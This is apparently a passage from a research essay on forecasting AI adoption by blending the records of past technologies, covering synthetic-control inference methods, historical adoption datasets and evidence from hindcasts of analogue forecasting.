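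An analyst could leave the target out of the count, so that it gets a p-value of zero if it ranks first. But the target would rank first by chance one time in 17, so this gives a false alarm 5.9% of the time instead of the intended 5%. She could also subtract a random amount from the p-value, which makes the error rate exactly 5%. Lei and Sudijono object that she could then try random seeds until one gives a significant result.

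They propose leaving out two cases at a time instead of one. This yields many more comparisons and therefore much finer p-values, but the proven limit on false alarms doesn't improve to match. With 6 cases, a 5% test is still only guaranteed to keep false alarms to at most 17%. In simulations based on the cigarette data, they removed California, drew 30 of the other states and picked one at random as the treated case. A 2% test gave false alarms less than 2% of the time, which was better than the guaranteed limit of 3.3%.

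### Would France have reunified?

A placebo test gives an exact error rate only if every case was equally likely to be the one affected. That is plausible for some natural disasters, an example from Lei and Sudijono, since an earthquake could have struck the next district instead. Abadie admits that it makes little sense for German reunification, asking "France would reunify with whom?" He uses equal chances as a benchmark for judging whether the target's gap is unusual, without claiming that reunification was assigned at random.

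Statisticians call cases *exchangeable* if swapping their labels would leave the probabilities unchanged. In *Identification and Inference for Synthetic Controls with Confounding* (2023), the validity of placebo tests with one treated case likewise depends on a symmetry condition on the cases compared.

Lei and Sudijono measure how unequal the cases' chances of being the affected one can be before a result loses significance. They let each chance range from $1/\Gamma$ to $\Gamma$ times the equal share. With their test, California's result stays significant at the 5% level until $\Gamma$ reaches about 1.4. The result could therefore lose significance if California was 40% more likely than average to adopt such a programme, and a state with a strong anti-smoking movement may well have been.

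Forecasting doesn't require an event to affect one case or another, so the forecaster instead has to assume that the method's error is no more likely to be large for AI than for a donor. This assumption is also doubtful. People forecast AI from a mix of technologies because it doesn't closely resemble any one of them, and the error for such a case is likely to be larger than most.

### Comparing AI with its own past

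We can compare a forecast's error for AI with its earlier errors for AI, rather than with its errors for other technologies. Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2017) do this for policy studies in *An Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Method for Counterfactual and Synthetic Controls*. They argue that assumptions about how one case's errors behave over time are weaker and more familiar than assumptions about how errors behave across states or countries, which are hard to justify.

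The same procedure gives a forecast if the donors' later outcomes are already known, as they are in event time. To forecast AI's share in year 5:

1. Pick a candidate value, such as 20%, and add it to AI's record as if it had already happened.
2. Fit the donor weights to all five years, including the invented one.
3. Calculate the residual for each year, which is the gap between AI and the mix.
4. Take the share of years whose residual is at least as large as the one for year 5. This is the p-value of the candidate.
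5. Repeat with other candidates, and keep those with p-values above 10%. They form a 90% interval.

Including the candidate in the fit matters because weights fitted only to past years make the past residuals too small. A mix of 50 donors can follow 19 years of history very closely, so the first new year's residual looks unusually large even if nothing has changed. In simulations with these numbers, tests that left the new year out of the fit had substantially wrong error rates, while tests that included it had nearly correct ones.

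If the residuals are exchangeable over time, the interval is exact, even if the model behind the weights is wrong. Otherwise, it is approximately right when the history is long, the weights are well estimated, and the errors follow the same distribution throughout. Chernozhukov and colleagues also have to assume that the event doesn't change how large the errors are.

Early adoption data violate the assumption that the errors have a stable distribution. When 3% of households use AI, the mix can hardly be 20 percentage points too high in a typical year, but at 50% it easily can. Using log-odds may help if the errors on that scale are about equally large at every level of adoption.

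The short record is a bigger problem. With four past years and one new one, the smallest possible p-value is 1/5. No candidate value can have a p-value as low as 10%, so the 90% interval includes every value from 0% to 100%. The forecaster needs at least nine past years to rule out any value at that level. With four, she can get at most an 80% interval, which depends entirely on the largest of four residuals.

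### Bounding two errors separately

Cattaneo, Feng and Titiunik (2021), in *Prediction Intervals for Synthetic Control Methods*, split the forecast error into the error from estimating the weights and the error from everything that happens to the target afterwards. They bound each part separately and add the bounds.

For the weights, they simulate random errors similar in size to the past residuals. They then calculate how far such errors could have shifted the estimated weights, within the standard rules for weights, and how much that would move the forecast. In the example with technologies A and B, a survey error of 0.2 points in year 4 moves the forecast for year 10 by 4 points. If there is a 95% chance that the survey error is within 0.2 points, the bound for the weights is ±4 points.

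If AI's later shock is also 95% certain to be within ±6 points, the whole forecast is at least 90% certain to be within ±10. Each bound fails at most 5% of the time, so the chance that either fails is at most 10%, however the two errors are related. Adding the bounds is cautious, because if the errors were independent and followed bell curves, about ±6 points would be enough for 90% certainty about the whole forecast.

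The later shock is much harder to bound because it hasn't happened yet. Cattaneo and colleagues offer three ways to estimate its likely size from past residuals. The first assumes only that extreme shocks are no more common than under a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, in the sense that

$$P(|u|\ge\varepsilon)\le 2e^{-\varepsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)} ,$$

once any predictable part of the shock has been removed. For 95% certainty this requires a margin of 2.7 standard deviations, where an exact bell curve needs only 1.96. The second method assumes that the shocks always have the same shape and differ only in their centre and spread. The third estimates the extreme quantiles directly by regression.

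All three assume that residuals from before the event are informative about shocks after it. Cattaneo and colleagues regard that assumption as strong. They suggest treating the result as a starting point, then enlarging the shock until the conclusion changes and asking whether a shock that large is plausible. Suppose a government would cancel a programme if it expected AI to reach less than half of households. If the forecast is 64%, with ±4 points for uncertainty in the weights, only a shock of more than 10 points would change the decision. That threshold may be more useful than an interval based on four residuals.

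They tested their intervals, which were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, on artificial data with 10 donors and 100 earlier periods. In one set of tests, the target also responded to one donor in a way that the chosen weights couldn't fully capture. When the donors' outcomes stayed around a stable level, intervals that used the first method for later shocks contained the true value 92% to 98% of the time, and conformal intervals did so 82% to 90% of the time.

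The difference was much larger when the donors' outcomes behaved like random walks. In this case, the target depended on both the level of one donor and changes in that level. The researchers held the donors' histories fixed and raised or lowered that donor's final value.

| Shift in one donor's final value (standard deviations) | Coverage of the prediction interval (first method) | Coverage of the conformal interval |
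|---|---|---|
| −1 | 97.9% | 89.6% |
| −0.5 | 97.8% | 98.5% |
| 0 | 97.0% | 17.0% |
| +0.5 | 95.6% | 0% |
| +1 | 93.5% | 0% |
| Average when all histories vary at random | 97.4% | 89.5% |

The conformal interval achieved its stated coverage on average but missed every time that donor jumped upwards. Average coverage over thousands of histories is of little use to someone who has one forecast to make and can see that a donor did something unusual at the relevant age. However, the comparison comes from the developers of the rival method, who chose the kind of error used in it. It also used a generous history of a hundred periods, and with only four, nobody could estimate how the residuals depend on ten donors.

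### When several sets of weights fit

Technologies A and B differ by only two points in year 4, so AI's early record barely distinguishes between them. If the survey could be wrong by up to 1.2 points, every mix of the two is possible, and the forecast for year 10 could be anything from 40% to 80%.

Koo and Guo (2026), in *Synthetic Control with Weight Uncertainty*, build a method around this problem. They don't choose a single best set of weights. They keep every set that satisfies

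$$\left|\frac{1}{T_0}\sum_{t=1}^{T_0}Y_{kt}\Big(Y_{1t}-\sum_jw_jY_{jt}\Big)\right|\le\lambda\quad\text{for every donor }k ,$$

where $T_0$ is the number of periods before the event, no weight is negative and the weights sum to one. With exact data and λ at zero, the condition says that the part of the target's history the mix leaves unexplained is unrelated to every donor. A positive λ also lets in weights that fit the past less well, in case the relation between target and donors changes later. Each set of weights implies an effect, so the answer is a range and not a point.

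The Basque study has this weakness. Incomes in most Spanish regions had correlations near one, and Koo and Guo found that small changes to the pre-terrorism data substantially changed which regions got weight. The estimated effect doesn't have to change as much, because different weights that fit the past may give the same later outcome.

When they need a single number, Koo and Guo report the value in the range closest to zero, or zero if the range includes it. If the range contains the true effect, this number never has the wrong sign and never overstates the effect. It is suited to judging whether a policy had any effect. But in a forecast of AI adoption, it would be the most pessimistic value, 40%, so the forecaster should report the whole range.

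The range depends on λ, and early data can't show how much the relation will change later. She could estimate a plausible λ by fitting weights to each donor's first four years and checking how far they had drifted by its tenth. This is circular, because it uses older technologies to judge how stable AI's resemblance to older technologies will be, but it is better than assuming no change.

### An interval from the donors' errors

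The simplest interval for a one-off forecast uses only the donors' errors. The forecaster predicts each donor from the other donors and records the error. With nine technologies in the pool, the errors for year 10 might be 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 11, 14, 18 and 26 percentage points.

If AI is exchangeable with the nine donors, its miss is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It has a 1 in 10 chance of being the largest, so there is a 90% chance that it is no more than 26 points, the largest donor miss. Around a forecast of 64%, that gives an interval from 38% to 90%. There is an 80% chance that AI's miss is no more than 18 points, the second-largest donor miss, which gives an interval from 46% to 82%.

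In general, the largest of $J$ misses covers the target with probability $J/(J+1)$.

| Donors | Smallest placebo p-value | Coverage using the largest miss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 83% |
| 9 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 16 | 0.059 | 94% |
| 19 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 99% |

A 90% interval therefore needs nine donors and a 95% interval needs 19, and that many technologies may not have usable records. A forecaster who quotes a 95% interval from five donors must be relying on a further assumption, such as that the errors follow a bell curve.

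The interval's width depends heavily on the donor with the largest miss. If she dropped the technology with the 26-point miss and the other misses stayed the same, she would have eight donors and a largest miss of 18. The interval would shrink from 52 points wide to 36, while its stated coverage would fall only from 90% to 89%. But that coverage would no longer be valid, because she has to choose the pool before looking at the errors, and she would have removed this donor for its large miss.

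The ranks are also only approximately fair, because the donors help to predict one another but AI doesn't help to predict any of them. In the extreme case of two donors, each is the only prediction for the other, so both misses are the same size. If all three outcomes are drawn independently from the same bell curve and the forecast for the target is the average of the two donors, the interval covers the target 55% of the time, not the 67% the formula gives.

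With nine donors and plain averages, coverage is back to about 90%. But synthetic control usually puts its weight on a few donors, so one odd technology can spoil several predictions at once. Near-duplicates such as the telegraph and the telephone might instead predict each other very well, which would make the method look accurate for reasons that don't apply to AI. To restore the symmetry, the forecaster can try candidate values for AI's outcome, as in the conformal method, and each time include AI as a donor for the other technologies.

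Even if the cases are perfectly exchangeable, the 90% coverage is an average over all the pools of nine she might have drawn. Some pools happen to contain only technologies with small misses, so their intervals are too narrow. If the misses are independent, one pool in ten gives an interval whose true coverage is below 77%.

### What the intervals leave out

All these calculations assume that AI's error comes from the same distribution as the errors used to estimate its likely size. With nine donors, if AI is twice as likely as an average case to have the largest miss, coverage drops from 90% to 80%. If it is three times as likely, coverage drops to 70%. Nobody can tell from the donors' records which multiple is right, because they don't include AI's tenth year.

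The forecaster may also doubt that any such comparison is valid. If she gives the assumption of exchangeability an 80% chance of being true, and can say nothing about the error if it is false, she can defend only 72% coverage for a 90% interval (80% of 90%). Adding a tenth or twentieth donor helps little, because her doubt about the assumption caps the coverage she can defend at 80%. To do better, she would have to add a separate scenario to the forecast that describes how AI might depart from the older technologies.

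None of these intervals account for uncertainty about the choice of pool and attributes. The forecaster can repeat the forecast without each donor in turn, or with other reasonable attributes, and publish the spread of results. But the spread covers only the alternatives she thought of. If every pool she tries consists of technologies that became famous, all the forecasts can be too high, and their close agreement will make the error look small.

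## Which records of past technologies could serve as donors?

A forecaster who wants a 90% interval from her donors' errors needs at least nine donors. Economists have collected figures on the spread of more than a hundred technologies, but many of these records start too late to compare with AI's first years, measure only one thing, or overlap with one another.

### Records of adoption

The best-known collection is the Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology (CHAT) dataset, which covers 104 technologies in 161 countries from about 1800 to 2003 (Comin and Hobijn, 2009, *The CHAT Dataset*). It includes electricity output, personal computers and internet users, which Comin and Hobijn class as general-purpose technologies, but no weapons. It also gives each country's population and GDP, but not how much any technology added to GDP.

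The 104 technologies are variables, and some of them describe the same technology. Ten of the 19 transport variables measure the number or tonnage of ships, and five cover railways. Another 44 variables are medical, such as the number of hip replacements. Excluding medicine and hotel beds and merging variables that describe the same thing leaves about forty technologies, by a rough count.

Most of CHAT's figures are counts of machines or output, such as telephone lines or kilowatt-hours, because the share of people who use a technology is hard to measure without surveys. For AI, surveys of users are the main source. The share of people who report using a technology isn't comparable with telephone lines per person, since one office may have fifty lines and a whole village may share one.

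CHAT grew out of a smaller dataset that covers 25 technologies in 23 rich countries from 1788 to 2001. In *Cross-Country Technology Adoption*, Comin and Hobijn (2003) point out that this dataset lacks figures for the early years of some technologies, a gap that matters a great deal for forecasting AI. Governments usually start counting a technology once it has become important. Alexander Graham Bell invented the telephone in 1876, but most countries published no figures on their networks until 1900. Only France and the United States have figures on car ownership fifteen years after Gottlieb Daimler's first motor vehicle of 1885.

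AI is in its fourth year, counting from the release of ChatGPT. The telephone's fourth year was 1880, which most countries' telephone records don't cover. For those countries, a forecaster can't choose weights by matching AI's early adoption to the telephone's and would have to match on other attributes.

American household surveys measure something closer to what surveys of AI measure. Our World in Data's *Share of United States households using specific technologies* (2017) runs from 1860 to 2019, but it combines more than fifteen sources. The figures for refrigerators and washing machines, for example, switch sources in 1992. The meaning of adoption also varies by technology. According to Our World in Data's *Technology Diffusion (Comin and Hobijn (2004) and others)*, it means access for running water, ownership for cars, and the share of dwellings, not households, for central heating.

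Two newer collections are larger. *Comprehensive national-level technology adoption dataset (1720-2022)* (Tankwa, 2025) merges 32 earlier sources covering 292 territories and lists each technology's sector, year and country of invention. The other is HATCH (Historical Adoption of Technologies). *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries* (Greene, Gidden and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,990 of its national records, covering 130 technologies and 228 countries.

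Neither CHAT nor the household series covers nuclear weapons, but that record is short enough to list here. The United States first tested one in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960, China in 1964, India in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Israel has never confirmed having any, but historians generally date its first to the late 1960s. South Africa built a few and gave them up. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes the start date of every nuclear power reactor.

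### Attributes ready for matching

HATCH is especially useful for building a composite analogue because Greene and colleagues scored its technologies on ten attributes, including year of first sale, unit price and size, amount of material per dollar of value, product lifetime, complexity, and whether individuals or firms buy the product.

To measure speed, they fitted an S-curve to each record and took its growth rate $k$. The time a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual level is then

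$$\Delta T=\frac{\ln 81}{k}.$$

The median growth rate is 0.16, at which a technology takes 27.5 years to spread. Newer, smaller, simpler and shorter-lived technologies spread faster. The median is 0.26 for digital technologies, or about 17 years, and 0.08 for infrastructure, or about 55 years. Classing AI as infrastructure because of its data centres therefore gives a forecast about three times as long as classing it as a digital product. Classing AI by unit price is also ambiguous, since a unit could be a $20 subscription or a data centre that costs billions.

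Even correct scores for AI's attributes would narrow the forecast only a little. No combination of attributes that Greene and colleagues tried explained more than 32% of the variance in speed. The remaining 68% corresponds to about 82% of the original standard deviation, so knowing the attributes would reduce the typical error by at most about 18%.

Greene and colleagues also found no significant interaction between a technology's complexity and its need for customization, which is mildly reassuring about whether the effects of attributes add up. But the effect of price is nonlinear. Cheaper technologies generally spread faster, yet the most expensive ones spread faster than those just below them in price. A blend of very cheap and very expensive donors could therefore have interpolation bias.

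### Records of cost and performance

The largest comparison of costs uses the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) covers yearly costs and output for 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer. The researchers included every technology they could find with at least ten years of both figures, no gaps, and a unit that stayed the same. They acknowledge that the last condition is loose, because a transistor in a modern chip may perform very differently from an early one.

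The records are 10 to 39 years long, too short to follow a technology like electricity from its first customers to saturation. Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* presents a later version, whose 66 cost series include nuclear power, solar panels and DNA sequencing.

Performance is harder to compare because each technology does something different. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) uses patents to estimate how fast nearly every definable technology improves each year. These estimates cover far more technologies than any set of historical records, but they come from a model, so a forecaster who uses them as outcomes will include the model's errors in the forecast.

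AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) collects historical measurements to find sudden jumps, and expresses the size of each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, which is a jump of 95 years.

The investigation covers 38 trends, of which 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years and 15 had one of more than a hundred. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats these shares as rough upper limits for technology in general. It also warns that the collection probably contains many minor errors. (One is the date of the printing press, which it gives as 1492, more than forty years too late.)

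### What could electricity, the internet and nuclear weapons have in common?

A blend needs one outcome that means the same thing for every donor. Adoption levels don't mean the same thing for these three technologies, because households adopt electricity, people adopt the internet, and states adopt nuclear weapons. Nine of the United Nations' 193 members have nuclear weapons, which is under 5%, but averaging that with the share of homes that have electric light gives a percentage with no clear meaning.

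The time from 10% to 90% of the eventual level is in the same unit for all three. If we count the nine states with nuclear weapons today as the eventual level, the first state made up 11% of it in 1945 and the eighth brought it to 89% in 1998. That took 53 years, about twice the median in HATCH. On this measure, nuclear weapons look like an ordinary technology that spread rather slowly. But the measure counts both nine states and nearly every home in a rich country as 100%, so it leaves out the most important difference, which is how widely each technology spread.

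CHAT's compilers have another way to convert adoption into years. They take a country's use of a technology in a given year and calculate how many years earlier the United States had last used it that much. This puts telephones and tractors on the same scale, but the method compares countries, and a new technology has no earlier adopter to compare against.

Comin and Mestieri (2022), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, separate how late a technology reaches a country from how intensively people there use it. Differences in arrival time explain a significant part of the divergence in incomes between countries in the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity explain the divergence in the twentieth. A forecast of only when AI will spread could therefore leave out much of its economic effect.

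Changes in cost or performance have a common unit too, such as percent per year or years of progress at the old rate. But the size of the change depends on which feature the forecaster measures. According to AI Impacts, nuclear weapons brought a jump of about 7,000 years in energy per weight of explosive, but no clear advance in energy per dollar. For telecommunications, it found no jump of ten years or more between 1840 and 2015 in a combined measure of capacity and distance. It did find a jump of more than 2,000 years in the speed of messages across the Atlantic when the first telegraph cable there opened in 1858.

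Productivity is a usable measure of the effects of electricity and the internet, but hardly of a weapon that nobody sells. Deaths might work for weapons, cars and medicines, but they would reflect little of the internet's effect.

A forecaster could measure regulation by counting the years from a technology's first use to the first national law on it. The United States passed its Atomic Energy Act in 1946, a year after the first bomb. For the internet, the figure depends on whether telephone law counts. The forecaster would have to make such judgements for every donor. Greene and colleagues decided against collecting policies for HATCH because doing so for 5,990 records wasn't feasible.

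Timing is therefore the only outcome that a forecaster could both define for all three technologies and find in existing records. She could reasonably combine the donors' times to a stated milestone, then forecast the size of the effects separately, using only donors whose effects are measured in the same unit.

### Many countries, few technologies

HATCH's 5,990 records don't amount to 5,990 donors. If a technology is easy to use, it tends to spread quickly everywhere, so its record in a second country adds less information than a record of a second technology. Suppose any two countries' speeds for the same technology have a correlation of $\rho$. For predicting a new technology, $m$ countries' records are then worth

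$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, the telephone's spread through 161 countries is worth about 2 cases, and no number of further countries could raise that above 2. With a correlation of 0.2, it is worth about 5.

The true correlation is probably not small. Comin and Hobijn (2003) found that among rich countries, the leading economies usually adopted a technology first and the rest followed in a similar pattern. Greene and colleagues found that a technology's attributes explain more of the variation in speed than countries' attributes do.

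Technologies from the same period also share shocks. In the analysis by Greene and colleagues, about a quarter of the HATCH records with a known first-sale date are for technologies first sold between 1877 and 1887. Those technologies went through the First World War, the Depression and the Second World War at nearly the same ages, so lining them up by event time doesn't average these shocks out. By the same formula, ten technologies whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.2 are worth fewer than four independent ones.

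Choosing donors from many periods reduces this problem but creates another, because technologies have been spreading faster. The median time from 10% to 90% is 44 years for the oldest technology in HATCH, from 1743, and about 7 years for the newest, from 2011. Some of this acceleration may be an artifact of which technologies the dataset includes. Greene and colleagues suspect that the older ones are also more complex and radical, because modern data collection picks up minor products too. Also, a technology first sold in 2011 can have completed most of its adoption curve by now only if it spread quickly.

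### The technologies that are missing

Nearly every technology in these collections succeeded. Governments didn't count the ones that never became important, and the Santa Fe data include only technologies with at least ten years of continuous production. Nagy and colleagues note that output rarely falls much in their data. Greene and colleagues say that relying on public adoption data biases HATCH towards technologies that reached the market and did well.

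CHAT records the decline of some technologies, such as sailing ships, telegrams and Bessemer steel. But these all succeeded before something better replaced them, so they don't show how often promising technologies fail.

Analysts can add to the bias when they clean the data. Greene and colleagues dropped every record that didn't closely follow an S-curve, showed decline, or grew implausibly fast, leaving 1,750 of the 5,990 records. (The unedited manuscript gives 1,555 elsewhere.) The filter makes sense for comparing speeds, but a forecaster who tested her method on the remaining records would underestimate its errors, because the filter removes technologies that stalled and restarted.

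An invented example shows how large the bias could be. Thirty technologies each reach 10% of households by their fourth year. By the tenth year, ten of them have reached 70% and the other twenty have stalled at 15%. The average across all thirty is 33%, but if only the ten successes left records, every blend of them predicts 70%.

AI already has hundreds of millions of users, so inventions that never found a market aren't a fair comparison. The relevant missing cases are technologies that reached a similar stage and then disappointed, such as supersonic passenger flight, which lasted from the 1970s to 2003. A forecaster could look for them by listing the technologies that newspapers and investors of each period expected to be important, then collecting records for the whole list.

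### A specimen donor pool

The table below lists eleven possible donors. Each date is the earliest that the documentation or history described above supports, so some series may start earlier. Dates for computers and the internet are given by decade. A dash means that this material doesn't show that a series exists, though one may exist elsewhere.

| Technology | Adoption | Unit cost | Performance | Effect on society |
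|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships | Early 1800s (number and tonnage) | – | 1637 (size of British warships) | – |
| Telegraph | By 1900 (telegrams sent) | – | 1858 (message speed by Atlantic cable) | – |
| Telephone | By 1900 (lines) | – | – | – |
| Electricity | By 1900 (output) | – | – | – |
| Aircraft | By 1960 (passenger travel) | – | 1903 (speed records) | – |
| Penicillin | – | – | – | 1916 (US deaths from syphilis) |
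| Nuclear weapons | 1945 (states that have them) | – | 1945 (energy per weight) | – |
| Solar panels | 1977 (output) | 1977 | – | – |
| Personal computers | 1980s (number in use) | Memory chips only, for under 40 years | – | – |
| Internet | 1990s (users) | – | 1975 (capacity of optical fibre) | – |
| DNA sequencing | – | 2001 | – | – |

No technology has entries in more than two of the four columns. Columns for regulation and for each technology's contribution to productivity would be empty. The only entry for an effect on society is less useful than it looks, because AI Impacts found that penicillin caused no jump in the trend of syphilis deaths.

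Nine of the eleven technologies have adoption records, the minimum for a 90% interval. But the telegraph and the telephone are near-duplicates, and personal computers and the internet arguably are too. Treating each pair as one case leaves seven donors, and an interval set by the largest of their seven forecast errors has at most 88% coverage.

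## Has forecasting by composite analogue worked on past technologies?

Seven donors are enough to test the method on an older technology. Such a test is a *hindcast*, a forecast of a past outcome made only from what people knew beforehand. Nobody appears to have published a hindcast for a composite analogue, which weights several past technologies to match a new one. *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals* (2026) observes that researchers who forecast from patents usually predict whether a field will emerge or a technology will succeed, and less often predict the path of a single new technology, as a composite analogue would.

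In 1985 Robert Thomas proposed forecasting a new product's sales from a weighted average of the growth parameters of similar products, giving more weight to those that shared more of its attributes. But *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics* (Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran, 2013) reports that he tested his proposal on only two data points. Better evidence comes from studies that tested parts of the method.

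### Experts' analogies for conflicts

In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) asked experts to predict decisions in eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, including a hostile takeover bid and a nurses' pay dispute. Each expert listed similar past cases, rated their similarity to the conflict from 0 to 10, and matched each case's outcome to one of the conflict's possible outcomes. The researchers then used the outcome matched to the highest-rated case as the forecast. They call this procedure structured analogies.

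| How the forecast was made | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Experts' own forecasts after listing analogies | 42% |
| Outcome of the closest analogy | 46% |
| Outcome shared by the most analogies | 40% |
| Outcome with the highest total similarity | 39% |

Structured analogies beat unaided judgement in seven of the eight conflicts. Their forecasts were right 56% of the time when experts listed two or more analogies and 38% when they listed one. Each forecast still came from the closest case alone, except when ratings tied, so this gap doesn't show that combining cases helps. Experts who recalled several cases may have known more about the subject or had a better case to choose from. When the researchers pooled the analogies, using four different rules, accuracy fell by six or seven points, to 39% or 40%. With only eight conflicts, that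 drop could be chance.

First-hand knowledge also seemed to help. Forecasts were right 49% of the time when the analogies came from the expert's own experience or that of someone close to them, and 37% of the time when they came from other accounts. Anyone who compares AI with the spread of electricity has to rely on other accounts.

### Borrowing a sales curve

Marketing researchers have a more direct test, because they forecast numbers and can average them. Most use a model that Frank Bass published in 1969. It assumes that some people buy a new product regardless of what others do, while others imitate earlier buyers. If $Y_t$ is the number of owners by year $t$ and $m$ is the number who will eventually own one, the number of new owners in a year is

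$$Y_t-Y_{t-1}=\Big(p+q\,\frac{Y_{t-1}}{m}\Big)(m-Y_{t-1}).$$

The first bracket is the share of people without the product who buy it this year, and the second is the number of people without it. That share starts at $p$ and rises with the number of owners, at a rate set by $q$. If $m$ is 100 million, $p$ is 0.02 and $q$ is 0.4, the product gains 2 million owners in its first year, 2.7 million in its second and 3.7 million in its third, and growth peaks at 11 million in the ninth. If $q$ is 0.8, growth peaks at about 21 million in the seventh year.

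A product that isn't on sale yet has no sales data for estimating $p$ and $q$, so forecasters borrow them from earlier products. Goodwin and colleagues tested this on American consumer electronics. They estimated $p$ and $q$ for 23 older products, such as colour televisions with stereo and fax machines, using sales up to 1995. They then forecast the yearly sales of 21 later products, including digital cameras and smartphones. The errors below are percentages of each product's average yearly sales.

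| Source of $p$ and $q$ | Average error | Average error without personal video recorders |
|---|---|---|
| One older product chosen at random | 69% | 66% |
| The most similar product | 65% | 61% |
| The three most similar (weights of 50%, 25% and 25%) | 59% | 50% |
| The five most similar, equally weighted | 53% | 47% |
| All 23, equally weighted | 53% | 51% |
| A regression on the products' attributes | 54% | 51% |
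| The best single product, chosen with hindsight | 30% | 30% |
| The product's own later sales | 14% | 14% |

Using several analogues worked better than using one, but most of the gain came from averaging. The most similar product was not significantly better than a random one, and there was no strong evidence that the three or five most similar products beat three or five random ones. With randomly chosen analogues, the error fell quickly as the number of analogues rose to five or six, then levelled off. The 30% error shows that a good match usually existed, but forecasters couldn't have used the similarity scores to find it in advance.

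Averaging may have helped with the sales forecasts and not with the conflicts because sales are numbers, so an analogue that is too high can offset one that is too low. A conflict has one outcome from a short list, so adding weaker analogies can only change which outcome the most analogies support.

The later products also spread faster than the older ones. Their values of $q$ tended to be higher, and the regression underestimated $q$ by 0.26 on average. Some of the later products had values unlike those of any older product, so no weighting of the older ones could have reproduced them.

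These errors would probably have been larger in a real forecast. The researchers acknowledge that they estimated $m$ for each new product from its own later sales. They also used $m$ and the length of the product's sales record to judge similarity, and nobody could have known either at launch. They rated whether each product was "highly useful/compelling" themselves, years after most of the products had gone on sale.

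### Predicting ownership from attributes

A more recent study, *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* (Vartanova, Selling and colleagues, 2026), covers a wider range of products. The researchers used years since launch and ratings of usefulness, enjoyment, ease of use and social approval to predict what share of American survey respondents' households owned each of 65 technologies. They predicted each technology's ownership from a regression fitted to the other 64.

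Predictions based only on years since launch had an average error of 14.4 percentage points. Adding ratings from people surveyed in 2022 reduced the error to 12.0. With AI ratings, it fell to 7.5 for GPT-5.5 and 7.1 for Claude Opus 4.7. However, the rated attributes did not predict how ownership changed between 2022 and 2025 any better than assuming no change.

This shows that attributes carry some information about how widely people adopt a technology. But it isn't a hindcast, because the regression could use data from products launched after the one it was predicting. The raters also had hindsight. All 65 products were on the market by 2018, so people rating them in 2022 could have seen which had caught on, and the AI models had probably been trained on text about it.

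To check for this, the researchers asked an older and a newer version of each AI model to rate 16 products launched in 2024 and early 2025. If the newer version had learned how the products fared, it should rate the successes higher and the failures lower than the older version did. The 65 established products show how much ratings change between versions for other reasons.

Adding information doesn't always improve a forecast. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tried to predict the years in which the frontier of 204 technological capabilities would advance. Adding indicators of the range of products on the market made the forecasts slightly worse on average, and worse in 15 of 19 test years.

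### Following a technology's own trend

A composite analogue also has to beat a forecast that extends the technology's own record. Researchers have tested such forecasts most thoroughly on costs. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, while under Wright's law it falls by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles.

Nagy and colleagues tested these and four other formulas on their 62 technologies by fitting each to the data before a given year and predicting the costs that followed. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, followed closely by Moore's law. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. One formula that combined time with production fit the past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

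Averaging forecasts from the two leading laws would not improve accuracy much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that in the vast majority of cases both forecasts erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly the errors of Moore's law should grow. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady trend, so each year's shock is permanent. If a forecaster estimates the trend from $m$ yearly changes (a different $m$ from the one in the Bass model) and predicts $\tau$ years ahead, the expected squared error is

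$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\Big(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\Big)$$

times the estimated variance of one year's noise. The $\tau$ term comes from future shocks, and $\tau^2/m$ from error in the estimated trend. Taking square roots gives the typical error as a multiple of one year's noise:

| Years ahead | Trend estimated from 5 changes | Trend estimated from 16 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
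| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

They checked the formula with more than 6,000 hindcasts on 53 technologies. The errors grew with the horizon at about the predicted rate, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by another of the same kind. Once they allowed for this, one error distribution described all the technologies well. The method therefore forecasts from the target technology's own trend and uses the older technologies to estimate the margin of error.

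The test relied on some hindsight. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs hadn't clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Someone forecasting at the start of those records couldn't have known which ones to drop.

One of their forecasts can now be checked against later data. Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and extending the trend of about a 10% decline per year gives roughly $0.30 for 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the 2023 cost at $0.26 in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 in 2013 dollars. That is a good result for a ten-year forecast, but it covers only one technology, and the two figures come from different datasets.

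Baumgärtner and Farmer also show how a single trend line can give a wrong forecast. The cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. Those costs make up a growing share of the total, so Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. They still regard the choice between Moore's and Wright's laws as an open question.

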